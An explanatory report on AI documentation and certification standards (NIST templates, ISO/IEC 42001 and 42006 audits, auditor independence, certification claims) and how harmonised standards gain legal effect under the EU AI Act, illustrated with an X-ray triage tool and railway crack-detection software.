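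Confidentiality rules cover CEN-CENELEC's ongoing projects, so outsiders know much less about the transparency draft, prEN 18229-2, than about the one on logging. According to an abstract published by StandICT, a European website on digital standards, the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, in any sector. Unlike the taxonomy, it therefore includes requirements that a company could fail to meet. Article 13 of the AI Act, which sets rules on information for users, suggests what those requirements will have to cover.

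Readers looking for more detail will need to check the date of each source, because Part 2 used to cover accuracy and robustness. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* still placed transparency in Part 1, with logging and human oversight. In March, the Serbian standards institute listed it in Part 3 with human oversight, and by July Portail Qualité listed it as Part 2.

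### NIST's draft templates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its drafts free of charge. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a "zero draft", a text that NIST wants to give standards committees as a starting point. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and plans to submit a revised version to the US committee that takes part in SC 42. If SC 42 accepts it as a project, the draft will enter the normal consensus process, during which NIST expects the text to change.

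The draft contains a template for models and another for datasets. Each field in a template is required, recommended or optional.

| Field | Models | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Optional |
| Design | Optional | (no such field) |
| Training | Optional | (no such field) |
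| Composition and provenance | (no such field) | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Optional |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

Only the first row is compulsory. A document that gave only a model's name and version number would conform to the basic template, as long as these were enough to identify the model. But the draft sets rules for anything else a company chooses to add. For instance, information about evaluation has to go in the evaluation field, which makes documents easier to search and compare.

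NIST requires so little because the templates have to suit every kind of model. Profiles, which extend the templates for a particular sector, risk level or region, can set stricter rules. A profile can make an optional field compulsory but cannot relax a required one. For example, hospitals could agree on a medical imaging profile that requires the evaluation field, with a subfield for error rates on each type of X-ray machine. The draft includes a default profile with more detailed fields and more requirements than the templates. A company that claims conformity should therefore say which profile it used.

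A more serious limitation is that the templates go no further than the model, which the draft defines as its architecture and parameters. Suppose the model inside the triage tool gives an X-ray a score of 0.37, and separate code marks everything above 0.40 as urgent. Lowering that cut-off to 0.35 would move the patient to the front of the queue, yet the cut-off is not part of the model. Amironesei and Dunietz left whole systems for future work because documentation practices for them are less mature. When NIST published an earlier outline, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, asked for clearer system-level guidance, as CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports. The group is right about what hospitals need, because a hospital installs a whole system, not a model alone.

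The most useful part of the draft may be its discussion of trade-offs. More detail helps experts but can overwhelm other readers, and it takes more work to keep up to date. Evaluation results that help a customer judge a model can also help an attacker. The draft recommends writing documentation throughout development, because people forget why they made a choice. It also recommends sharing the work among the people who made the choices. Each company decides how to apply these recommendations based on its own objectives.

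### A disclosure for the X-ray tool

The triage company might publish the following information, and a hospital might try to check it before buying.

| What the company discloses | Can the hospital check it? |
|---|---|
| The tool is version 3.1, and the model file has a stated digital fingerprint | Yes, if it has the file |
| The tool is for adults and rejects X-rays of patients under 18 | Yes, by submitting some |
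| In the company's test, it marked 273 of 300 collapsed lungs as urgent (91%) | Not without the company's test images, but it can run its own test |
| It is less accurate on X-rays from portable machines | Yes, with enough X-rays of its own |
| It logs the time, version, score and priority of every X-ray | Yes, by submitting some and reading the log |
| The company trained it on 410,000 X-rays from 12 hospitals | No |
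| Two radiologists labelled each training X-ray | No |

A digital fingerprint, a term that ISO/IEC 12792 defines, is a short sequence that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. If the hospital calculates the fingerprint of its own copy of the model and it matches the one in the disclosure, the disclosure is about that model. If the tool runs on the company's servers, the hospital has no file to check and has to trust the company even about the version number.

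The hospital could check the 91% figure by running the tool on 50 archived X-rays in which radiologists had confirmed a collapsed lung. Suppose the tool marks 38 of them, or 76%, as urgent. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 86%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. This doesn't show that the company lied. Both figures could be correct if the hospital uses more portable machines than the company's test sites did, but the hospital's own figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to buy the tool.

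The disclosure also gives the share of collapsed lungs that the tool marks as urgent, but not the share of healthy chests. A tool that marked every X-ray as urgent would score 100% on the company's measure and be worthless for triage. A heading such as "functional correctness" does not prevent this kind of omission, so a reader has to know enough to notice it. The list of limitations may also be incomplete. The hospital can confirm the stated limitation about portable machines, but its own tests cannot confirm that the company has listed every limitation.

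Patients cannot check any of the seven rows. The last two concern the past, so examining the finished product would not show whether they are true. An auditor with access to the company could examine its contracts with the 12 hospitals and a sample of the labelling records. The hospital buying the product would then be relying on an independent party as well as the seller, so a disclosure is more useful if it names who has checked each entry.

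### What developers disclose in practice

The best-known measure of disclosure by large AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The fall may be partly due to harder new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The spread between companies is more informative than the fall, because IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose most of this information and stay in business, which weakens the argument that commercial secrecy makes such disclosure impossible.

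Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models after release. Anyone can test a model's answers, but outsiders have few ways to find out these other things for themselves, so they depend on the companies to disclose them.

Smaller developers usually publish a model card, a short document about a model's purpose, training and performance. Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Most of the widely downloaded models had a card. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. This is understandable, since a developer already knows how it trained the model but has to do extra work to find the model's weaknesses.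 Unfortunately, a hospital would read the sections on limitations and evaluation first. The evaluation field is optional in NIST's templates as well.

Both studies count what developers disclose but cannot establish whether it is true. A false statement about training data would earn a company the same credit as an accurate one, unless someone knew it was false.

### Good paperwork, poor system

ISO/IEC 12792 sets no minimum for performance, so a company could fill in every element of its taxonomy honestly and still sell a bad product. Suppose the X-ray tool finds only 55% of collapsed lungs, and the company reports this under the correct heading. Even with complete documentation and a working log, nearly half of the patients with a collapsed lung would wait in the ordinary queue, and the company would have done nothing that conflicts with the standard.

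Good documentation can even make matters worse by attracting users. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads, although the models had not changed. Some new users may have learned that a model suited their needs, which is the purpose of documentation, but others may have trusted it more because it looked professional. Download figures do not show how many users were in each group.

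People usually defend disclosure by saying that it lets others find the fault, and in the example it does. A buyer who reads page 31 will choose another tool, and a competitor's sales staff will certainly read it. Without the disclosure, each hospital would have to discover the 55% for itself, probably through its own patients. Disclosure also makes it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know.

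But the reply works only if readers understand the document. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, warns that transparency becomes "performative" when companies disclose information that people find hard to interpret. Somebody must also have the means to test the claims, which a large teaching hospital has but a village clinic lacks. And whoever finds a fault must be free to talk about it. If the licence forbids customers to publish test results, the hospital that measured 76% can protect its own patients but cannot warn the clinic. Before signing, a buyer should ask for the right to test the tool on its own X-rays and publish the results.

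## How do these documents relate to other AI standards, and which of them can be certified?

A hospital or railway operator that cannot test an AI product itself may look for a certificate instead. Most AI standards do not lead to one, because they only define terms, give advice or describe methods. The best-known exception is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. Its relationship to the other documents is easiest to see by following a single requirement through them.

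### One requirement, from risk to record

Suppose the railway company decides that its software must find at least 90% of cracks in rain.

The requirement should come from a risk assessment, which is the subject of ISO/IEC 23894. A team lists what could go wrong: rain hides a crack, the software misses it, nobody inspects that stretch on foot, and the rail breaks under a train. The team then chooses controls, such as a minimum detection rate or more frequent inspections. ISO/IEC 23894 gives advice on this process but no numbers, so the team has to justify the 90% itself. If the camera train passes every month and the software misses one crack in ten, it will probably miss more than one crack in 1,000 three times in a row. One in 1,000 would be the rate if the misses were independent, but software that overlooks a faint crack in March will probably overlook it in April too.

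The company and its customer also need to use terms the same way. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the general AI vocabulary, and the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059 classifies the requirement under robustness.

The company next needs a metric. ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure classifier performance, including recall, the share of real cracks that the software finds. The company still has to decide whether to count photographs or cracks. If one long crack runs through five photographs and the software flags it in two, recall is 40% by photograph and 100% by crack.

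The test data can change the result just as much, and the ISO/IEC 5259 series deals with their quality. Suppose 400 photographs taken in rain are labelled "crack" and the software flags 352 of them. Recall is 88%, so the software fails. But 20 of the photographs it did not flag turn out to show only scratches. Without those 20, recall is 352 out of 380, or 92.6%, and the software passes. The correction is legitimate only if somebody rechecked all 400 labels, because rechecking only the photographs that the software did not flag can raise the score but never lower it.

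The ISO/IEC 42119 series, which Portail Qualité listed as under development in July 2026, covers testing of AI systems in general, while the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers statistical tests of robustness. If the software could slow trains without human approval, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series would matter too. It is also under development and concerns functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly when something goes wrong. An engineer would then have to consider both how often the software fails and what the train does when it fails.

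Finally, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have people and procedures for keeping the records and acting on them. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard should require traceability from each hazard to its controls, and from each control to the tests that check it. An auditor could then trace the hazard "crack missed in rain" to a test report. If the report covers version 2.3 and the company now sells version 2.4, the auditor has found a gap in the evidence for the current version.

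### Which documents can lead to a certificate?

A certifier needs requirements to check and a scheme that sets the rules for checking them. Most of the documents lack at least one of these. In the table, "with a scheme" means a certifier could use the document if somebody wrote the missing rules, including any pass marks.

| Document | What it governs | Does it contain requirements? | Can a certificate be issued? | What the certificate would confirm |
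|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | No, definitions | No | |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Managing AI risks | No, guidance | No | |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Types of information to disclose | No, a taxonomy | No | |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring the performance of classifiers | Yes, on method | A laboratory report is more suitable | A measured value for one version and one dataset |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Data quality | Yes, in Part 3 | Part 3, with a scheme | The organisation manages data quality as Part 3 requires |
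| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Proving robustness properties | Yes, on method | A laboratory report is more suitable | A verifier's results for stated inputs |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Statistical tests of robustness | Yes | After publication, with a scheme | One version passed thresholds that its developer set |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series (in development) | Testing AI systems | Depends on the part | With a scheme | The tester followed the required process |
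| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series (in development) | Functional safety | Planned for Part 1 | With a scheme | A safety function meets stated requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Yes | Yes | The management system meets the standard within a stated scope |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Accreditation instead | The body is competent to certify |
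| ISO/IEC 42007 (draft) | Designing assessment schemes | No, guidance | No | |

Agarwal and Nene classify ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard and TS 4213 as an assessment procedure. An organization can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001 without taking the measurements set out in TS 4213.

The table covers organisations and systems, but a European technical report, described in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, also includes data, designs, claims and persons among the things that can be assessed. In 2026, CEN and CENELEC published EN 18274, which sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, though a customer would learn even less about the software from an ethicist's certificate than from the company's.

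### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems. According to the Washington think tank CEPA, companies that adopt it must decide who is responsible for their AI, look for risks, record their decisions, track how well things are working and deal with problems.

The railway company first defines the scope of the certificate, for example "development and maintenance of crack-finding software at the Leeds office". The certificate would then not cover a chatbot that the company's sales team uses. But the certifier has to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so the company could not leave out the team that tests the software.

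The company then selects controls, measures for dealing with the risks it has identified. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them, on subjects such as data quality, event logs and information for users. The company records its choices in a statement of applicability and justifies anything it leaves out. For example, a company that only uses AI developed by others could reasonably exclude controls on development.

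The control on verification and validation requires the company to define how it checks its AI systems and to set its own criteria for those checks. This is the closest the standard comes to a robustness test.

The audit has two stages. In the first, auditors review the management system's design on paper and decide whether the company is ready for the next stage. In the second, they check whether people follow the system. If the company's procedure requires a rain test before each release, they ask to see results from some of these tests.

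Auditors classify any failures as major or minor. Before the certifier can grant a certificate, the company must correct any major failure and the certifier must verify the correction. For a minor failure, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. A certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a recertification audit in the third.

### Who may carry out the audit?

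ISO/IEC 42006, published in July (ISO/IEC, 2025), contains special rules for certifiers that add to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB, India's accreditation body, sets out clauses from both standards in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers that apply for accreditation.

Each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of experience related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent practice in auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know about machine learning and the client's line of business.

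A year of AI experience is not much for judging a robustness test. An auditor might confirm that a test report exists without noticing that 1,000 photographs treated as independent came from the same video. The requirement that the audit team be competent as a group helps, and the team can bring in technical experts, but the result depends on whom the certifier sends.

The pool of experienced people is also small. A team leader normally needs experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, which means until the end of 2027 at the latest, experience of three information security audits can count instead. This exception is practical because the first audits need leaders, but a customer reading a certificate from 2026 cannot assume that the team leader had audited AI management before.

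The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". Its staff can teach public courses if they stick to generic information. The people who did the audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate.

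The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes a mandatory annex on audit time, which affects how much auditors can examine. Under the annex, audit time depends partly on how many people work on the AI life cycle and can be adjusted for other factors. These adjustments matter because even a small team can put a harmful product on the market.

### Why the certificate does not show how robust a model is

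Suppose the railway company's procedure requires the head of engineering to approve any software that finds less than 90% of cracks in rain. Version 2.4 finds 71%. The head of engineering approves it in writing because customers also inspect the track on foot. An auditor who finds the test result, the reasons and the signature may well conclude that the procedure works. The company would then keep its certificate even though the software misses 29% of cracks in rain.

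This outcome does not necessarily mean the audit failed. One stated aim of the second stage is to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". ISO/IEC 42001 sets no detection rate, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) points out that it is a management system standard, not a technical specification for individual systems.

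Auditors have to determine whether the organisation has achieved the objectives of its management system. If the company had made 90% detection in rain one of those objectives, an auditor would have to look at the result, but the company could equally have chosen "review all customer complaints within ten days". The certificate identifies the version of the statement of applicability, which lists controls, but does not have to include objectives or results.

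Auditors may also see less than customers expect. A client can tell the certifier that it cannot share confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material, and must postpone the audit if it cannot. A valid certificate therefore does not show that anyone outside the company examined the model or its training data.

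Audits also rely on sampling. If the company skipped the rain test for one of twelve releases and the auditor checks three releases at random, the auditor will miss the skipped test three times out of four. Every audit report must include a disclaimer about sampling, but customers rarely see the report.

The insurance rules reflect the same limit. Certifiers must have insurance for damage caused by a client's failure to meet its organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001. A note in the standard adds that this is not product liability.

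The certificate has some value as indirect evidence. It could give a railway operator reason to trust that version 2.5 will also go through testing, but the operator would still need the test report to find out how version 2.5 performed.

### Certifying a product or an engineering process

Product certification could fill the gap, but it needs a scheme. ISO describes ISO/IEC 42007 as a high-level framework and guidance for developing and operating conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, including certification schemes. The German accreditation body DAkkS, which is helping to write it, calls it a supplement to ISO/IEC 17067, the general standard on product certification schemes.

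A joint group of SC 42 and CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, is responsible for the draft of ISO/IEC 42007. The wording may still change, since the German public enquiry ran until 3 November 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026). A much earlier version, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), had a clause on the need for a scheme. That is a sensible place to start, because a certificate that no customer or regulator wants adds cost with little benefit.

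ISO/IEC 17067 describes several types of certification scheme. In the simplest, a laboratory tests a sample of the product, and the certificate covers only what the laboratory tested. A more demanding type combines an initial test with audits of the management system and later checks on the product. This type suits AI better because developers keep changing their models.

A scheme for crack-finding software would have to settle at least these points:

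- **Object:** version 2.4 on a named trackside camera, or every version that meets certain conditions.
- **Requirement:** for example, at least 90% of cracks found in rain, with the whole confidence interval above 90%.
- **Test data:** photographs that the laboratory keeps secret, so that developers cannot train on them.
- **Changes:** a retrained model needs a new test, while a new menu colour does not.
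- **Surveillance:** the laboratory repeats the test every year with new photographs.

The secret photographs are probably the most expensive item, and they become less useful with repeated use. A developer that submits 20 versions and learns whether each one passed gradually learns something about the test, so the laboratory has to limit attempts or replace the photographs.

ISO/IEC 42001 could still play a part in such a scheme. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, a product certifier can use a management system certificate to avoid repeating checks. The railway company would not have to prove again that it controls changes to its software, and the certifier could spend its time checking how the system performs in rain.

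Some certification schemes already exist. LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, launched one in 2021 for the processes companies use to make AI. It covers design, development, evaluation and maintenance in operation. Auditors look at how a company carries out each stage, so the scheme is closer to everyday engineering than ISO/IEC 42001. But the certificate is for the process, so it does not give the railway operator a detection rate for a particular product.

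IEEE's CertifAIEd programme assesses AI systems against criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. Agarwal and Nene report that India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, and that it includes certification processes. A good fairness rating would not show whether a system works reliably in rain or fog, so a customer needs to check which property a scheme covers.

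Autischer and his co-authors give a rare account of what technical testing adds to a review of documents. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which works like a detailed questionnaire about a single system. They applied it to a system that recognises emotions in faces, which was part of an art installation where viewers' expressions changed the course of a film. The original software was no longer being developed, so they rebuilt the neural network and assessed the new version.

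The first assessment failed because the data had too little information on race, age and other characteristics to check fairness. Technical tests during the improvement work revealed further problems with the documentation, the testing procedures and the consistency of the system's performance. After these were fixed, the system met the criteria for reliability and fairness in a second assessment.

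The study supports the idea that assessors should run a system as well as read about it, but it is weaker evidence about certification. Autischer and colleagues examined two of the catalogue's six dimensions, partly for lack of time, and the same team built, repaired and judged the system. They call the exercise "self-certification", but in ISO/IEC vocabulary certification requires an independent third party. A commercial certifier could not have certified a system it had helped to repair.

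### How many certificates are there?

No good public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates seems to exist yet. Such figures usually come from the ISO Survey, but an infographic on the 2024 edition, Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), lists 16 management system standards without ISO/IEC 42001. It gives 1,474,118 certificates for quality management (ISO 9001) and 96,709 for information security (ISO/IEC 27001).

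The next edition counts valid accredited certificates at the end of 2025, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). Certifiers can also issue certificates without accreditation, but the count excludes these.

Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is still quite new. CEPA reports that in January 2026 the UK's national accreditation body accredited BSI to certify organisations against the standard. BSI now has accreditation from three bodies. In a survey published by BSI, 26% of organisations said they were taking steps to align with the standard. This figure is a poor substitute for a count of certified organisations, because BSI sells the certification and "taking steps to align" can include steps as minor as buying a copy of the standard and holding a meeting.

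### Can a customer trust an auditor whom the company pays?

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally chooses and pays its certifier, so a strict certifier may lose the client to a more lenient one. The ban on consulting removes another conflict of interest but does not remove this one.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The study included 473 plants, 233 of them in the treatment group.

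The researchers changed several things at once for the treatment group. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Their more honest reports also led the plants to reduce pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

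This may carry over to AI certification, where auditors have the same incentive because the client chooses them and can choose another auditor next time. Evidence from other industries supports this. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. The study was observational, so suppliers that paid may have differed in other ways.

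But the size of the effect in Gujarat is a poor guide to ISO/IEC 42001 because the two cases differ in three ways. The plants faced a legal limit and possible penalties, whereas a company that fails an ISO/IEC 42001 audit may lose only a marketing advantage or a contract. Accreditation bodies also supervise certifiers and can withdraw their accreditation. The third difference is less reassuring. A lenient judgement about a management system is harder to expose than a false pollution reading, because an engineer can measure a chimney again, whereas two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a risk review was adequate.

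The experiment cannot show which change accounted for most of the effect, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Paying auditors from a central fund might achieve little if nobody repeats their measurements.

The findings apply best to product tests. If a laboratory reports that the railway software finds 92% of cracks in rain, a second laboratory can repeat the measurement. A scheme owner could assign laboratories at random, pay them from a fund that all applicants contribute to, and repeat one test in five. Someone with authority over the applicants, such as a regulator or a group of large customers, would probably have to impose this, since few companies would volunteer for an auditor they cannot choose.

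Even an honest auditor can miss a dangerous product by looking mainly at procedures. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. PIP knew about inspections in advance and hid the evidence before they took place. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the devices, although it had to act if there was evidence of a problem.

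Certifiers of AI management systems also agree audit dates with the client in advance. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows unannounced visits, for example to investigate a complaint, but does not make them routine. A company that wanted to deceive an auditor would therefore have time to prepare its records, but would find it much harder to prepare for a test on photographs it had never seen.

### How to word a certification claim

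Press releases can easily misstate what was certified. But the headline of IT Business Net's *42Gears Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* (2026) is good because it gives the edition of the standard and makes clear that the certificate is for a management system. A reader would still need to know the certificate's scope and who issued it.

The financial services group IQ-EQ (2025) had achieved certification but called it accreditation, writing that it was "among the first in our sector to achieve this accreditation". Certifiers need accreditation, so the mistake makes the company sound like a body that can approve others.

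The employment company G-P (2026) went further, adding "Setting the Global Standard for Trust and Ethical AI in Global Employment" to the headline that announced its certificate. An audit of one company's management system cannot establish that claim, and a hurried reader could conclude that someone had tested the company's AI and found it ethical.

The railway company could word its own claims as follows.

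| Misleading wording | What is wrong | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Our crack-finding software is ISO/IEC 42001 certified." | The certificate covers a management system, not software | "Our management system for developing crack-finding software is certified to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 by [certifier]." |
| "We are accredited to ISO/IEC 42001." | Accreditation is for certifiers | "[Certifier], which [accreditation body] accredits, certified our AI management system." |
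| "All our AI meets international standards." | The scope is one activity at one office, and there are many standards | "The certificate covers software development in Leeds. It does not cover our sales chatbot." |
| "ISO certification proves that our software is robust." | ISO issues no certificates, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no level of robustness | "In a laboratory test, version 2.4 found 368 of 400 cracks in rain (92%). The report is available on request." |

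The last of the accurate versions leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because the certificate adds nothing to a measured detection rate.

Certifiers have to enforce some of these distinctions. According to NABCB, a certificate for an AI management system must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The certifier's mark may not appear on products, their packaging or laboratory test reports, so the railway company could not add it to the report on version 2.4. Packaging can carry a statement about the management system if it names the company, the standard and the certifier and does not imply that the product itself is certified.

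Anyone who doubts a claim can ask the certifier whether the certificate is valid and what its scope is. In most cases the certifier has to answer. It must also deal with misleading references to its certificates, and can ask for a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, or go to court.

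## Does following a standard show compliance with the EU AI Act?

Following a standard gives a company a legal advantage under the AI Act only if the European Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the duties the standard covers. By early December 2026, the Commission had cited one standard for the Act, on quality management, and none on robustness or transparency.

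The Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its technical requirements to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or identifying people by their faces. Others are high-risk because they belong to a product, such as a medical device, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. The X-ray triage tool would be high-risk because it is medical software that an outside body has to assess. The company that makes it is the "provider" and the hospital that uses it is the "deployer".

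These requirements probably do not apply to the railway company's crack-finding software. EU rail law is in Section B of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Annex III's critical infrastructure entry covers road traffic and utilities but not railways. In 2026 the EU moved machinery to Section B as well. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* now requires the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into machinery law instead. A railway operator can still demand the same evidence in its contract.

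### What Articles 13 and 15 require

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while Article 13 covers information for deployers.

| Provision | Duty | Example for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| 15(1) | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout the system's life | It still finds collapsed lungs two years after installation |
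| 15(3) | Declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use | "Marks 91% of collapsed lungs as urgent" |
| 15(4) | Be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and control feedback loops if the system keeps learning | It copes with a badly positioned patient |
| 15(5) | Resist outsiders who try to exploit its vulnerabilities | Nobody can push a patient down the queue by altering an image file |
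| 13(1) | Be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | A radiologist can tell what a score of 0.37 means |
| 13(2) | Come with concise, complete, correct and clear instructions | The warning about children is easy to find |
| 13(3) | Include a list of specified information in the instructions | The instructions name the provider and explain how to maintain the tool |

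A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs affect what it learns later. If the X-ray tool ranks a type of image as unimportant, doctors may examine those images less carefully and record fewer problems. A tool that learned from these records would rank such images even lower.

Article 13(3)(b)(ii) links the two articles by requiring the instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. So if the company knows that its tool misses more collapsed lungs on images from portable machines, it must tell the hospital, although the ISO/IEC transparency taxonomy would not require it to.

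None of these paragraphs sets a numerical threshold, so a provider could argue that 91% accuracy is "appropriate" while an authority argues that patients need 97%. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not prescribe any. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail.

### How a standard acquires legal effect

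Under Article 40(1), a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers, provided the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. A standard gains this legal effect in six steps, most of which the Commission described in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

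1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. It first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and updated the request in June 2025. CEN and CENELEC have to report on their progress every six months.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes a draft. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they do not draft the text or vote on it.
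3. The draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies vote on it, and anyone can send comments through them.
4. CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish the standard, normally after a second, formal vote.
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard meets the request and adequately covers the legal requirements.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption starts here.

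A company that follows a standard after step 4 but before step 6 gets no presumption of conformity, even if the text is the same at both steps. The letters "EN" at the start of a standard's number show only that the European bodies have adopted it. For example, EN ISO/IEC 12792, the European edition of the transparency taxonomy, is a European standard but has not been cited under the Act.

For the fifth step, the Commission uses a checklist it agreed on with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company. The Commission has often relied on outside consultants for this assessment in other fields, but for the AI Act it uses its own staff, mainly from its AI Office.

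The presumption shifts the burden of proof, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. Suppose an authority doubts that the X-ray tool is robust enough for images from portable machines. If the company followed a cited standard, it shows that it conforms to the relevant clauses, and the authority then has to prove that the tool nevertheless breaches the Act. Otherwise, the company has to persuade the authority that its tests and thresholds were appropriate.

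The authority can succeed, for example by finding that the tool misses half of the collapsed lungs in images from portable machines and arguing that the standard has shortcomings. Under Article 82, it can also require action against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

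### Annex ZA and the duties a standard leaves out

The presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that" the standard covers a requirement. A provider can check this coverage in an annex, usually called Annex ZA, which matches legal requirements to clauses of the standard. Drafters normally label this annex "informative", although it is probably the part most relevant to a lawyer.

The following table imagines an Annex ZA for a future robustness standard. The clause numbers are invented.

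| Part of Article 15 | Clauses in the standard | What the provider must show in another way |
|---|---|---|
| 15(1), appropriate level of robustness | 5 to 7 | |
| 15(3), declaration of accuracy | None | The instructions state the level of accuracy and the metrics |
| 15(4), errors, faults and inconsistencies | 6 and 7 | |
| 15(4), feedback loops | None | The provider controls them if the system keeps learning |
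| 15(5), attacks | None | The system resists them |

A provider that met every clause of this standard could claim the presumption of conformity for robustness under Article 15(1) and for part of Article 15(4), but it could not say that its system "complies with Article 15".

A standard can also cover only part of a requirement listed in a row of the annex. Suppose the X-ray tool reads the doctor's referral note as well as the image, but clauses 6 and 7 contain tests for images only. The presumption would not extend to typing errors in the note, even though the annex lists 15(4). The company would need to test for those errors itself and explain why its tests are adequate.

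A provider may also apply only part of a standard and claim the presumption of conformity for that part. This is useful for a company that already has a better test than the standard's, but some providers would then lose the right to assess their own system.

### When does a provider need an outside body?

A provider must carry out a conformity assessment under Article 43 before selling a high-risk system. It either does this itself or involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose.

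| System | Who assesses it | How harmonised standards affect the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, such as software that identifies people in a crowd | The provider or a notified body | The provider may assess the system itself only if it has applied the standards in full |
| Other systems in Annex III, such as recruitment software | The provider | Not at all |
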